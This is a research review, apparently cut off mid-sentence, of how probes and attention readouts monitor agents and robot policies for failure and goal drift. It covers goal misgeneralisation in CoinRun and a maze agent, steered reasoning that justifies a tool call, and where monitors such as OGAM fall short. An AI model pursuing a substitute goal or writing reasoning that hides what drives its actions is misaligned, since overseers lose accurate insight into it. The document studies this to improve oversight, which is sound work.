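*Goal-Drift Probes*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, predicts an agent's failures rather than its next action. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and does household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. Linear probes on its activations predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989.

If long runs usually fail, a probe could do well at this from the step number alone. The researchers therefore removed all information about the step number that a linear probe could use, and the AUROC stayed at 0.939 or higher in every layer. A baseline that used only the agent's behaviour, probes on random projections of the activations, and probes trained on shuffled labels all did far worse.

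The signal also carried over to types of task left out of training (average AUROC 0.99) and appeared in a second model, Llama-3-8B (0.97 to 0.98). On two new collections of runs, the AUROC was lower, at 0.88 to 0.91, which is probably a better guide to how well the probe would work in practice.

But predicting failure doesn't identify the target. The directions that marked different kinds of failure were similar, with cosines of at least 0.79, so the probe mostly detects that the agent is about to fail in some way. Suppose the agent has to put a clean mug in a cabinet. It might be about to pick up a bowl, or to put the mug away dirty. The probe could raise the same alarm in both cases, so an operator could pause the agent but wouldn't know which action to block.

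Another probe identified the agent's task with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. But the prompt states the task, so the probe may only be recovering what the agent was told, as with a probe that identifies the object named in a robot's instruction.

### Reading the written reasoning instead

An observer could also get early notice by reading the agent's reasoning as it appears. This works well if the reasoning produces the decision, but less well if the action is already determined before the reasoning starts. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a tool. Before the first word of reasoning, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 in every combination of model and benchmark. The probe's accuracy dropped early in the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end.

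The researchers then added a vector that pushed the models toward or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while a vector from an unrelated task reversed none. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool controlled the volume, one model normally replied that it could not play music. With the vector added, it wrote reasoning that justified setting the volume to 100, then did so. Someone reading that reasoning would have predicted the call but not learned that the vector caused it.

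However, the researchers kept adding the vector while the model was reasoning and answering. The experiment therefore shows that this direction affects the decision, but not that the state before the reasoning was enough to determine it.

The prompt may also reveal the decision. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* that replacing a verb such as "write" with "discuss" reliably changed whether a model called a tool. An observer could use the same clue without a probe. Some probes also perform worse than those of Esakkiraja and colleagues. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a probe on GPT-OSS caught 74% of the steps that needed a tool and raised a false alarm on 23% of those that did not, as calculated from the paper's reported counts.

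In some agents, the decision seems to form during the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that must choose whether to intervene or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a text-only baseline. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the same point scored 0.997 and the text baseline 0.621. When the model reasoned, its decision became readable only near the end of the reasoning.

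An agent can also name the right target in its reasoning and then act on a different one. In an example from *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), the instruction was to click the link to the left of "Side effects". The agent correctly named that link, "Interactions", in its reasoning but clicked a link on the right. A program could catch this kind of mistake before the click by checking whether the element at the coordinates the agent wrote is the one named in its reasoning.

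## Do the readouts hold when the scene, the task or the goal changes?

Researchers usually fit and test a readout under similar conditions, but a monitor has to work in whatever conditions the agent meets later. A change in conditions can alter the policy's behaviour while the readout still works. When Srivastava and Aqlan switched OpenVLA's instruction mid-run, it followed instructions much less often than in ordinary runs. Their goal probe, trained on ordinary runs, still distinguished fairly well between runs that followed the new instruction and runs that did not.

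In other cases the behaviour stays the same but the readout no longer matches it. When Zhang and colleagues swapped two objects, π0.5's arm mostly went to the same place as before, but attention from the object's name moved with the object. The attention and the arm's movement had matched before only because the object was normally in that place.

A readout can also stop marking the agent's target when the agent behaves differently in a new scene. A maze-solving network, described below, learned to fetch cheese that always lay near the top-right corner. In new mazes it sometimes passed up the cheese and headed for the corner, and the activations that mark the cheese then no longer marked its target. This failure is hard to notice from the readout alone, because the readout can look just as clear as before.

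### A drawer that moves without the robot

In ordinary recordings, the drawer and the robot's arm move together because the robot pulls the drawer open. A probe that estimates how far the drawer is open could therefore do well by relying on the arm. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* by moving the drawer while the arm stayed still.

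The researchers recorded a simulated robot opening a drawer and turning a faucet, then ran the images through two frozen policies, OpenVLA and SmolVLA. They used linear probes on the activations to estimate the drawer's position or the faucet's angle. For the controlled test, they used 12 new starting positions per task. They held the robot in each of four poses and set the drawer or faucet to six positions per pose.

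Their main measure, which they call endpoint gain, is a response ratio. If $q_1$ and $q_K$ are the object's true positions at the two ends of the tested range, and $\hat q_1$ and $\hat q_K$ are the probe's estimates, the ratio is

$$g = \frac{\hat q_K - \hat q_1}{q_K - q_1}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the estimate changed by the correct amount, 0 means it did not change, and a negative value means it changed in the wrong direction. If the drawer moves from 0 to 160 millimetres and the estimate goes from 10 to 42, the ratio is 32/160, or 0.2. The table gives the averages.

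| Object and policy | Error in ordinary runs | Error when only the object moves | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, SmolVLA | 5.6 mm | 74.2 mm | 0.18 |
| Drawer, OpenVLA | 3.9 mm | 75.9 mm | 0.15 |
| Faucet, SmolVLA | 4.4° | 38.4° | 0.02 |
| Faucet, OpenVLA | 3.3° | 37.1° | 0.05 |

The probes did worse than a fixed guess of 100 millimetres, which would have given an average error of 51 millimetres on the six drawer positions. The robot poses came from fairly early in the runs, when the drawer has probably not moved much, and the errors are about what one would expect from a probe that kept estimating that the drawer was nearly closed. The six positions average 91 millimetres, so an estimate that starts at zero and rises at 18% of the correct rate would be off by 82% of that on average, or 74 millimetres.

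Kim and colleagues also predicted the drawer's position in ordinary runs using only the elapsed time and the robot's configuration. This was accurate to 1.5 millimetres, better than either probe. The probes could therefore have inferred the drawer's position from the robot, though this doesn't prove that they did. It's also possible that the probes fail on any unfamiliar picture, and that an open drawer with the arm still far from it looks unlike anything in the training data. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

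The images contained the needed information, since a rule given only the box around the drawer had a response ratio of about 1.07. When the researchers restricted the probes to activations at the drawer's own patches, the ratio rose to just over 0.5 for both policies, but the same restriction helped much less with the faucet. The problem also appeared with π0, GR00T N1.6 and four general-purpose image networks, where the drawer ratio ranged from 0.11 to 0.34.

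In a small follow-up, a SmolVLA policy failed in seven of 20 attempts to open a drawer in LIBERO. At the last reading in each failed run, the drawer was completely shut, but the probe estimated that it was between 97 and 125 millimetres open. The probe's errors were largest in these failed runs, so a monitor that relied on it could miss the failures an operator would most want to know about.

### What different training data changed

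Kim and colleagues trained one set of probes on 36 ordinary pictures and another on 36 controlled pictures with the same drawer or faucet positions. For the drawer in SmolVLA, training on the controlled pictures reduced the error from 52.6 to 26.5 millimetres when only the drawer moved, but increased it from 37.4 to 53.1 millimetres in ordinary runs.

Adding the 36 controlled pictures to the full set of ordinary ones gave a better trade-off. With a small neural network as the probe, the error for a separately moved drawer fell from 78.5 to 39.4 millimetres, while the error on ordinary pictures rose only from 3.7 to 5.3. However, when the drawer stayed still and the robot's pose changed, the estimate varied by 39 millimetres instead of 13. No mixture that the researchers tried improved every measure. Stability when the robot moves is only informative if the probe also responds to the object,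 because a probe that always gives the same answer would be perfectly stable.

The pattern did not recur with a mug that could stand anywhere on a surface. The response ratio was again low, at 0.14, but the probe was already inaccurate in ordinary runs, with an error of 128 millimetres. The error was smaller, at 40 millimetres, when the researchers set the mug's position themselves. The evidence for accurate probes that barely respond therefore comes from hinged and sliding parts, whose movement is closely tied to the robot's, unlike that of an object waiting on a table to be picked up.

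A low ratio is also weak evidence about what the policy can do. On a stove task, a probe had a ratio of about 0.01, but the policy succeeded in 60 of 64 runs. The policy may use information that this probe did not extract.

Some probes still work when the scene changes. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a probe trained on ordinary runs of MolmoBot, an open robot policy, to detect whether the gripper was touching the target object. It was right 91.3% of the time. When the object was moved in the simulator to cause an early touch or a sudden slip, the probe still did well above chance.

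The probe for the phase of the task (reaching, grasping, placing) depended on motion. When the researchers froze the arm during a reach, the probe's output shifted incorrectly toward "grasp", but the policy also issued more commands to close the gripper. The readout no longer described the scene correctly, but it still gave a useful hint about the next action, which matters more for monitoring the agent's target.

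### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also keep its skills in new conditions but use them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with CoinRun, a game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

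Counting coins would have hidden this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, so the standard agent probably picked up most of its coins in passing.

Langosco and colleagues defined the phenomenon so as to exclude mere incompetence. They compared how probable an agent's path $\tau$ is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents with how probable it is under a mixture of arbitrary policies. For the goal-seekers, this is

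$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $R$ ranges over possible reward functions and $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each. An agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new conditions but its path fits the goal-seekers better. In a small grid, the path of an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a log probability of −14.1 under the goal-seekers and −30 under the arbitrary policies. For an agent that got stuck, the values were −72 and −69. The same calculation gives a probability for each possible goal, but only from a path that the agent has already walked, and it becomes impractical in large environments.

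The CoinRun agent's internal signals gave a misleading picture of its target. Besides choosing actions, the network estimates future reward. This estimate was highest at the end of the level and did not clearly depend on whether the coin was visible. A saliency map for the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. An observer might have mistaken the wall for the agent's target. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got there, although its reward estimate peaked just before the wall. Unlike the part of the network that estimated reward, the part that chose actions had learned to move right.

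More varied training largely prevents this failure. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

### Cheese or corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of another of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. They ran the agent in about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, and in the rest it mostly kept going toward the corner.

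Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were active at the location of the cheese, including in places where the agent had never seen cheese in training. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from a maze with the cheese somewhere else. This changed the most likely action at the dividing square in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. They also set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, and the agent often went toward the corresponding spot. Sometimes it ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any of the edits.

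The channels thus correctly mark where the cheese is and help cause the agent to seek it, but they don't determine whether the agent will go there. An observer who always took the marked spot as the target would have been right in about 71% of the mazes. Mini and colleagues did better without using the activations. They predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the cheese to the dividing square along the path, and from the cheese to the dividing square in a straight line. A probe for the choice itself would have to beat that figure to show that the activations add anything.

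Later work has concentrated on predicting such choices from outside. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find one coloured shape in a maze, or one and then another, and tested them in new mazes with two objects. They gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the agent's choice as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

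If one object scores 2 and the other 1, the agent should choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. In 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were therefore quite orderly, although nothing in their training required this.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when the second rewarded something else. An observer who knows only an agent's latest task could therefore miss a target left over from an earlier one. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of trials. Neither result supports a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

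*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for levels where the intended goal and its usual substitute lead to different behaviour. The researchers also scored their agents on the substitute goal, to check that low scores on the intended goal were not due to a lack of skill. Tests of readouts need the same check, because an arm can fail to grasp the right object without having aimed for a different one.

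### Robot policies between the words and the scene

Zhang and colleagues found that robot policies can reach for the same wrong place for two different reasons. When the researchers swapped the requested object with another, five of the six policies closed the gripper almost exclusively at the object's old position, and the sixth, π0.5, usually did too. The policies could have been repeating the scene's usual task, or they could have associated the object's name with its old position. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still performed the scene's usual task. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in that object's training scenes.

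This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found that π0.5 went for the scene's usual object in most such trials, but the results may be compatible because several objects share a training position. If the scene's usual object now stands where the requested object stood in training, π0.5 would make the same movement whether it was reaching for the usual object or for the requested object's old position. We can tell these habits apart only with requests for which the two places differ.

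Policies are less likely to touch the requested object when a familiar one is visible. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave three policies new but feasible instructions in LIBERO scenes. Averaged over all the new tasks, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs and the object from the scene's original task in 65.6%. When the researchers removed the original object from one set of scenes, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, averaged over the policies. The original object had evidently been drawing the arm away, but even without it, the arm failed to touch the requested object in over a third of runs.

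In *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three policies (π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT) instructions that the scene made impossible to follow. An instruction in their benchmark, ICBench, might call for a white bowl when the only bowls are black, or tell the robot to put a bottle under a cabinet instead of on it. They tested four kinds of contradiction on three sets of tasks. In 31 of the 36 combinations of policy, contradiction and task set, the policy still completed the original task at least 90% of the time, and the lowest rate was 76.4%.

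Picking up the black bowl may be a reasonable response to a request for a white one. Putting a bottle on the cabinet after an instruction to put it underneath is harder to justify, and resembles OpenVLA's failure to respond to the word "not".

In the OpenVLA-OFT attention maps that accompany these tests, attention stayed on the same conspicuous parts of the familiar scene whatever the instruction was. The arm also carried on as usual, so attention agreed with the arm. In π0.5, attention from an object's name followed the words, but the arm's movements did not. This difference may be partly due to which tokens were examined, because the ICBench analysis concerns attention from the position that predicts the action, not from an object's name.

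Whether attention tracks the named object also depends on the policy and the object. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's name attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%, but attention in π0 and π0-FAST did not follow the bottle. Even in π0.5, name attention distinguished soup and butter from other objects but hardly distinguished barbecue sauce. Jiang and colleagues found cases in which attention from the new target's name stayed on the old object. A rule such as "the most attended object is the one named in the instruction" therefore needs checking for each policy and object.

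The ICBench study also changed the attention weights directly. In OpenVLA-OFT, it moved weight from attention sinks among the text tokens to the other words. On LIBERO-Goal, completion under contradictory instructions fell from 90–98% to 58–70%, while success with normal instructions stayed at 98%. Attention to the words can therefore influence this policy's actions. The same change had little effect on π0.5, which still completed 83–96% of tasks under contradictory instructions.

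### Tests that break the usual correlations

Suppose a robot usually picks up a bowl at place A. A bottle is at B in this scene but was at C when the robot learned to pick it up. Place D is empty. The table shows which place a readout would indicate in three tests, depending on what the readout tracks.

| Test | Requested object's current position | Requested object's usual place | Place of the scene's usual task |
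|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the bowl, moved to D | D | A | A |
| Ask for the bowl, swapped with the bottle | B | A | A |
| Ask for the bottle, nothing moved | B | C | A |

Moving the object shows whether a readout follows the object or its old place. Swapping it with another object does the same, but leaves something graspable at the old place, so a mistake sends the robot to a specific wrong target instead of closing the gripper on air. Of these tests, only changing the instruction while leaving the scene alone can distinguish the requested object's usual place from the scene's usual task. This test works only if A and C are different places and the robot could carry out the new request.

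A readout of the target has to indicate where the arm goes next, which may vary between episodes of the same test, so no single column is the correct answer. After a swap, for example, π0.5 usually went to the old place but sometimes reached the moved object.

The policies also reached an object less often the farther it had moved. In a test that left the old places empty, π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30, and 24% of those that had moved farther. π0 reached none that had moved more than 20 centimetres, but it reached 42.5% of those that had moved less, although its name attention does not reliably follow a moved object. The policies can apparently correct a familiar reach when the object comes into view near the gripper. After a short move, the object, its usual place and the arm's path may therefore be too close together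 to tell what a readout is following.

Larger moves produce scenes unlike the training data, so a readout may fail because the image is unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this by accepting only starting positions for the mug that were both physically stable and well covered by the training data. Of 64 candidates, 43 passed the stability check and 5 passed the coverage check, but none passed both.

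## How early and how reliably have internal monitors warned?

An alarm can warn that a robot's current attempt will fail or that its arm is moving toward a particular object. Most monitors that researchers have run as alarms predict only failure. But they use the same attention weights and activations as the target readouts, and their tests cover thresholds, false alarms and timing, which studies of targets mostly leave out.

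### Comparing attention with a successful run

In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that stops a robot when its attention no longer develops as it did in a successful run. They tested it in simulation on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks with the policies OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and UniVLA.

OGAM weights the attention on the image by its influence on the action and sums it for each object, much as the KNOWS filter does. It then groups the objects by their role in the instruction. Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate", and the attention shares are 0.30 for the bowl, 0.20 for the plate, 0.15 for the stove, 0.05 for the wine bottle and 0.10 for the gripper, with the rest on the background. OGAM records 0.50 for the named objects, 0.15 for their strongest competitor (the stove), 0.05 for all other objects and 0.10 for the gripper. It takes the square root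 of each value so that one large share doesn't dominate.

The grouping makes different tasks comparable, but it discards information about the next target. If all the attention on the bowl moved to the plate, the value for the named objects would still be 0.50.

Successful runs can go through the same steps at different speeds. OGAM therefore uses dynamic time warping, which can match one moment in a run with several moments in another but keeps them in order. If $c(i,j)$ is the difference between moment $i$ of the current run and moment $j$ of the successful one, summed over the four values, the cost of the best match up to that point is

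$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

Suppose one of the values goes 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 in the successful run and 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 in a slower one. A moment-by-moment comparison would give a difference of 0.6 at the second moment, but the best match leaves no difference. A run that stays at 0.2 also matches the beginning of the successful run perfectly, although the robot is making no progress.

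OGAM therefore computes two scores. The on-track score compares the current run with the opening portion of the successful run that matches it best, and rises when attention follows a different path. The completion score shows whether the whole successful sequence has appeared yet, and stays high if the robot stalls. OGAM subtracts from each score the average for successful runs of the same task at the same moment. It ignores the first two seconds, while attention settles, and stops the robot once either score has stayed above its threshold for three seconds, so the earliest possible stop is at five seconds.

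### Setting the threshold from successes

OGAM sets its threshold by a form of conformal calibration, which Srivastava and Aqlan also used for their goal probe. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* gives a simple version of the recipe. The researcher runs the monitor on $n$ successful episodes, notes the highest score in each and sorts these from low to high. If the false-alarm rate should be at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest, where

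$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

Suppose the highest scores in nine successful episodes are 0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.52 and 0.77, and the researcher accepts 20% false alarms. Then $k$ is 10 × 0.8, or 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.52. The highest score of a tenth successful episode is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it has a 20% chance of ranking ninth or tenth and exceeding the threshold. For a 5% limit, $k$ would be 10 × 0.95, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine scores. The researcher would need at least 19 successful episodes.

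This reasoning assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new success comes from the same source as the old ones, so every order of the ten scores is equally likely. A new kitchen or camera angle can break the assumption by raising the scores of good runs. Even when the assumption holds, the 20% is an average over possible calibration sets, and nine unusually smooth runs would give a threshold that is too low. The method also does not guarantee that the alarm will catch any failures, since a monitor that produced random numbers could meet the same false-alarm limit.

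In OGAM, each successful run's score is the lowest threshold that would have let the run continue. OpenVLA had 63 successful runs, so with a 5% limit the threshold is the 61st smallest score. OGAM uses the same runs to estimate the average course of a task, leaving out one at a time. Because of this reuse, Darwish and colleagues treat the 5% as a target rather than a guarantee.

### What OGAM caught and missed

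All four policies completed the ten tasks with the original instructions. Darwish and colleagues then gave each policy 130 rewordings, with every object in its usual place. Success rates ranged from 48% for OpenVLA to 92% for π0.5. The table shows how OGAM performed on these runs, which lasted up to 20 seconds. The last three columns give the share of failures that other signals caught at similar false-alarm rates.

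| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Median stop | Attention on named objects only | Robot's actions | Probe trained on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s | 51% | 72% | 73% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s | 53% | 80% | 100% |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s | 82% | 100% | 82% |

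OGAM caught 87% to 100% of failures and stopped 3% to 5% of successful runs. The simplest readout, attention on the named objects, caught only 40% of UniVLA's failures. Without time warping, OGAM's detection rate for UniVLA fell to 60%, so the order and timing of attention evidently matter.

The robot's actions are an important comparison because an onlooker can see most of what they reveal. Monitoring them with the same time-warping rule caught 72% to 100% of failures, depending on the policy. The reported percentages work out to 96 of the 118 failures across all four policies, compared with 106 for OGAM. Nearly all of the difference comes from OpenVLA. The two methods did equally well for π0.5, and monitoring actions caught one more failure for UniVLA.

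The test conditions also favoured OGAM. Only the wording changed, so each run could be compared with a successful run in the same scene. When the researchers computed the average course from a third of the successful runs and calibrated on the rest, detection for OpenVLA-OFT fell from 87% to 76%.

The median stop of 5.0 seconds for π0.5 is the earliest that the rule allows, so attention in most of those runs differed from that in successful runs almost from the start. In one OpenVLA run, attention shifted completely away from the requested bowl and drawer and toward the plate. OGAM stopped the robot at five seconds, which avoided 15 seconds of handling the wrong object. These times are measured from the start of the run, so they aren't lead times and don't show how many stops came before the robot touched the wrong object.

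In most of the failures that OGAM missed, the robot attended to the right object but then mishandled it. In those runs, a target readout could have identified the object correctly without warning of the failure. Some false stops had a harmless cause, such as attention moving from the gripper to the object a second earlier than in the successful run.

In a test that concerns the target itself, Darwish and colleagues also combined the verbs and objects of LIBERO-Goal into 87 new instructions, 24 of them feasible. No policy followed any of them, and OpenVLA often performed a task from its training instead. In 23 of the 87 runs, the arm engaged with the named object that best matched the request. The median share of early attention on that object was 0.26 in these runs and 0.06 in the others, and this share distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.79.

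That is some evidence that early attention reveals whether the arm will reach for a given object. However, the instructions name different objects, and some objects may attract both the attention and the arm whatever the instruction is. For example, naming the plate tended to make OpenVLA handle the bowl. Comparing only runs whose instructions name the same object would remove the effect of these differences between objects. OGAM's alarm rejected all 87 runs, so it doesn't separate the two groups.

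### Three heads that follow a route

In *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs that a robot following directions through a building had left its path. They studied NaVILA, a navigation policy with 1,024 attention heads. When the robot followed the ideal path, some heads linked early camera images with the beginning of the instruction and later images with its end. From these heads, the researchers picked the three whose focus changed most when the robot left the path.

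Their alarm compares the average entropy of the three heads, $E_t$, with its average over the previous ten steps:

$$R_t = \frac{E_t}{\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} E_{t-i}}.$$

The alarm goes off when the ratio $R_t$ exceeds 0.95 for nine steps in a row. The researchers describe a high ratio as a sudden dispersion of attention, but attention that stays equally spread out gives a ratio of 1, which already exceeds the threshold. In effect, the rule flags robots whose attention goes nine steps without becoming noticeably more focused.

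In buildings known from training, the three heads detected 44.6% of the runs with a deviation and raised a false alarm in 11.7% of normal runs. In new buildings, they detected 41.9%, with 9.6% false alarms, while a simple rule that checks whether the robot has stopped moving detected 29.6%, with 5.9% false alarms. Because the rule raised fewer false alarms, the heads' advantage is smaller than the detection rates suggest. On a second dataset with more complex instructions, the heads detected 32.7% of deviations in new buildings, with 9.7% false alarms.

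The alarm detects deviations more than it predicts them. In runs that started well and then went wrong, the robot typically left the path after six or seven steps and stayed off it for nine or ten, so waiting for nine suspicious steps can use up most of the time off the path. A late alarm is less harmful here than with a robot arm because a mobile robot can often retrace its route, and the researchers' system returns it to the last safe point. The alarm does not indicate where the robot was heading.

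### What a clock can detect

Many benchmarks end a run as soon as the robot succeeds and let failed runs continue to the time limit. A rule that raises an alarm at a fixed time can then look like an excellent failure detector. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, calculated how well such a clock can do. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone. If $F_S(\tau)$ and $F_F(\tau)$ are the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by step $\tau$, the best a clock can reach is

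$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \max_\tau\left[F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)\right]\right).$$

If 90% of successful runs and 10% of failed runs have ended by step 30, an alarm that flags every run still going at that step has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, even though it uses no data from the robot.

Li and colleagues compared FIPER, a monitor that combines the novelty of the camera images with the uncertainty of the planned actions, with a clock that uses only elapsed time. On PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a block into place, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.712, compared with 0.971 for the clock. Among runs still going at a quarter of the maximum length, where a clock is no better than chance, FIPER scored 0.533 on PushT and between 0.547 and 0.669 on three other tasks. On a measure that gives more credit for early alarms, however, the clock never significantly beat FIPER.

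The researchers also ran 816 new episodes with GR00T N1.7. Changing only the rule for when an episode ends raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965. In a separate test of 1,248 episodes, adding camera images to the robot's state and actions raised the AUROC for failure prediction by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 the researchers had set in advance as useful.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that on one set of LIBERO tasks, successful runs took a median of 13 planning steps and failed runs took 28. The number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. Four detectors had AUROCs between 0.444 and 0.629 when limited to the first five planning steps of every run.

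Some monitors have elapsed time built into their scores. *SAFE* (2025) describes a widely used failure detector, on which the probe in the table of OGAM's results is modeled. The detector is a small network trained on a policy's last-layer activations from successful and failed runs. In one version, the network outputs a positive number at each step, and the score is the running total, so it can only rise. Li and colleagues note that the tests in *SAFE* cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest, which keeps longer runs of that task from scoring higher because of their length. In those tests, the running-total version had an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks left out of training, with a range of 0.73 to 0.85.

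Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on successful demonstrations to estimate how much of a task remains. If $\hat\zeta_t$ is that estimate, between 1 at the start and 0 at the end, and $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run, the alarm score is

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right).$$

The score is positive when the robot seems to be behind schedule. But it would also rise steadily if the probe gave the same estimate at every step, so elapsed time may explain part of its AUROC of 0.909 on whole simulated runs.

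At a 5% false alarm rate, this monitor caught none of the failures in the first quarter of the episode. It caught 19% by the halfway point, 54% by three quarters and 64% by the end. A version of the SAFE detector with memory did somewhat better, catching 11%, 37%, 59% and 72% by the same points. Both monitors are good at detecting a run that has gone wrong, but for most failures the alarm came in the second half of the episode or not at all.

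### Training on the period before the failure

VLA-TuG, the monitor in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, learns only from the part of each failed run up to the decisive mistake. Failed runs often continue long after that point, and a probe trained on all of the footage may learn to recognize a robot that has already failed. To locate the mistake, the researchers had Google's Gemini model watch the videos and mark when it became apparent or when a human operator would have taken over. Their main measure counts an alarm only if it comes by the marked time.

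The measure is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A monitor that flagged failures no more often than successes would score at most 20%. On unfamiliar tasks in simulation, VLA-TuG scored between 39.0% and 47.9%, and the SAFE detector with memory scored between 30.1% and 51.2%. VLA-TuG's largest lead in LIBERO-X, a varied set of simulated tasks, was 39.0% to 30.1%, when a whole skill was missing from training. On a real robot, VLA-TuG scored 25.8% and the SAFE detector 25.1%, not far above 20%.

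Much of that advantage seems to come from the choice of training period. When the researchers labelled every step of a failed run as a failure, as *SAFE* does, VLA-TuG's score for new skills dropped from 39.0% to 21.6%. Its score for new tasks that used familiar skills fell only from 40.2% to 38.4%.

VLA-TuG also sets its threshold differently, to limit missed failures as well as false alarms. It tests each possible threshold on successful and failed calibration runs, and accepts it only if there is strong statistical evidence that the false-alarm rate is below one limit and the rate of timely detection is above another. With 80 successful runs and a 20% false-alarm limit, 16 false alarms would be exactly at the limit, so an acceptable threshold must produce considerably fewer. If no threshold passes, the method does not return one.

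The table compares the two methods on LIBERO-X with a false-alarm limit of 20%. VLA-TuG's method also had to catch at least 35% of failures in time. Each of the 14 trials split the data differently.

| | VLA-TuG's method | Ordinary conformal calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a threshold | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Limit met on familiar tasks | 7 of 7 | 8 of 14 |
| Limit met on unfamiliar tasks | 5 of 7 | 3 of 14 |
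| Average false alarms, unfamiliar tasks | 15.5% | 37.2% |
| Failures caught in time, unfamiliar tasks | 37.0% | 61.8% |

With false-alarm limits from 15% to 50%, VLA-TuG's method stayed within the limit on unfamiliar tasks in 40% to 86% of the trials where it gave a threshold. Ordinary calibration did so in at most 21%. No threshold passed with a 10% limit, and even a 10% false-alarm rate is high for a robot that works all day.

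The comparison slightly favors VLA-TuG's method because it leaves out the trials where no threshold passed. The method is also reliable because it is cautious. It averaged 10.4% false alarms on familiar tasks, about half of what the limit allowed, but it caught far fewer failures in time on unfamiliar tasks. Ordinary calibration also stayed within the limit on average on familiar tasks, with 19.2% false alarms, though a limit that holds on average can be exceeded in many individual trials.

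With limits on both kinds of error, the researchers could also calculate how likely an alarm is to be right. If a share $\pi$ of runs fail, at least a share $\beta$ of failures set off the alarm and at most a share $\alpha$ of successes do, then

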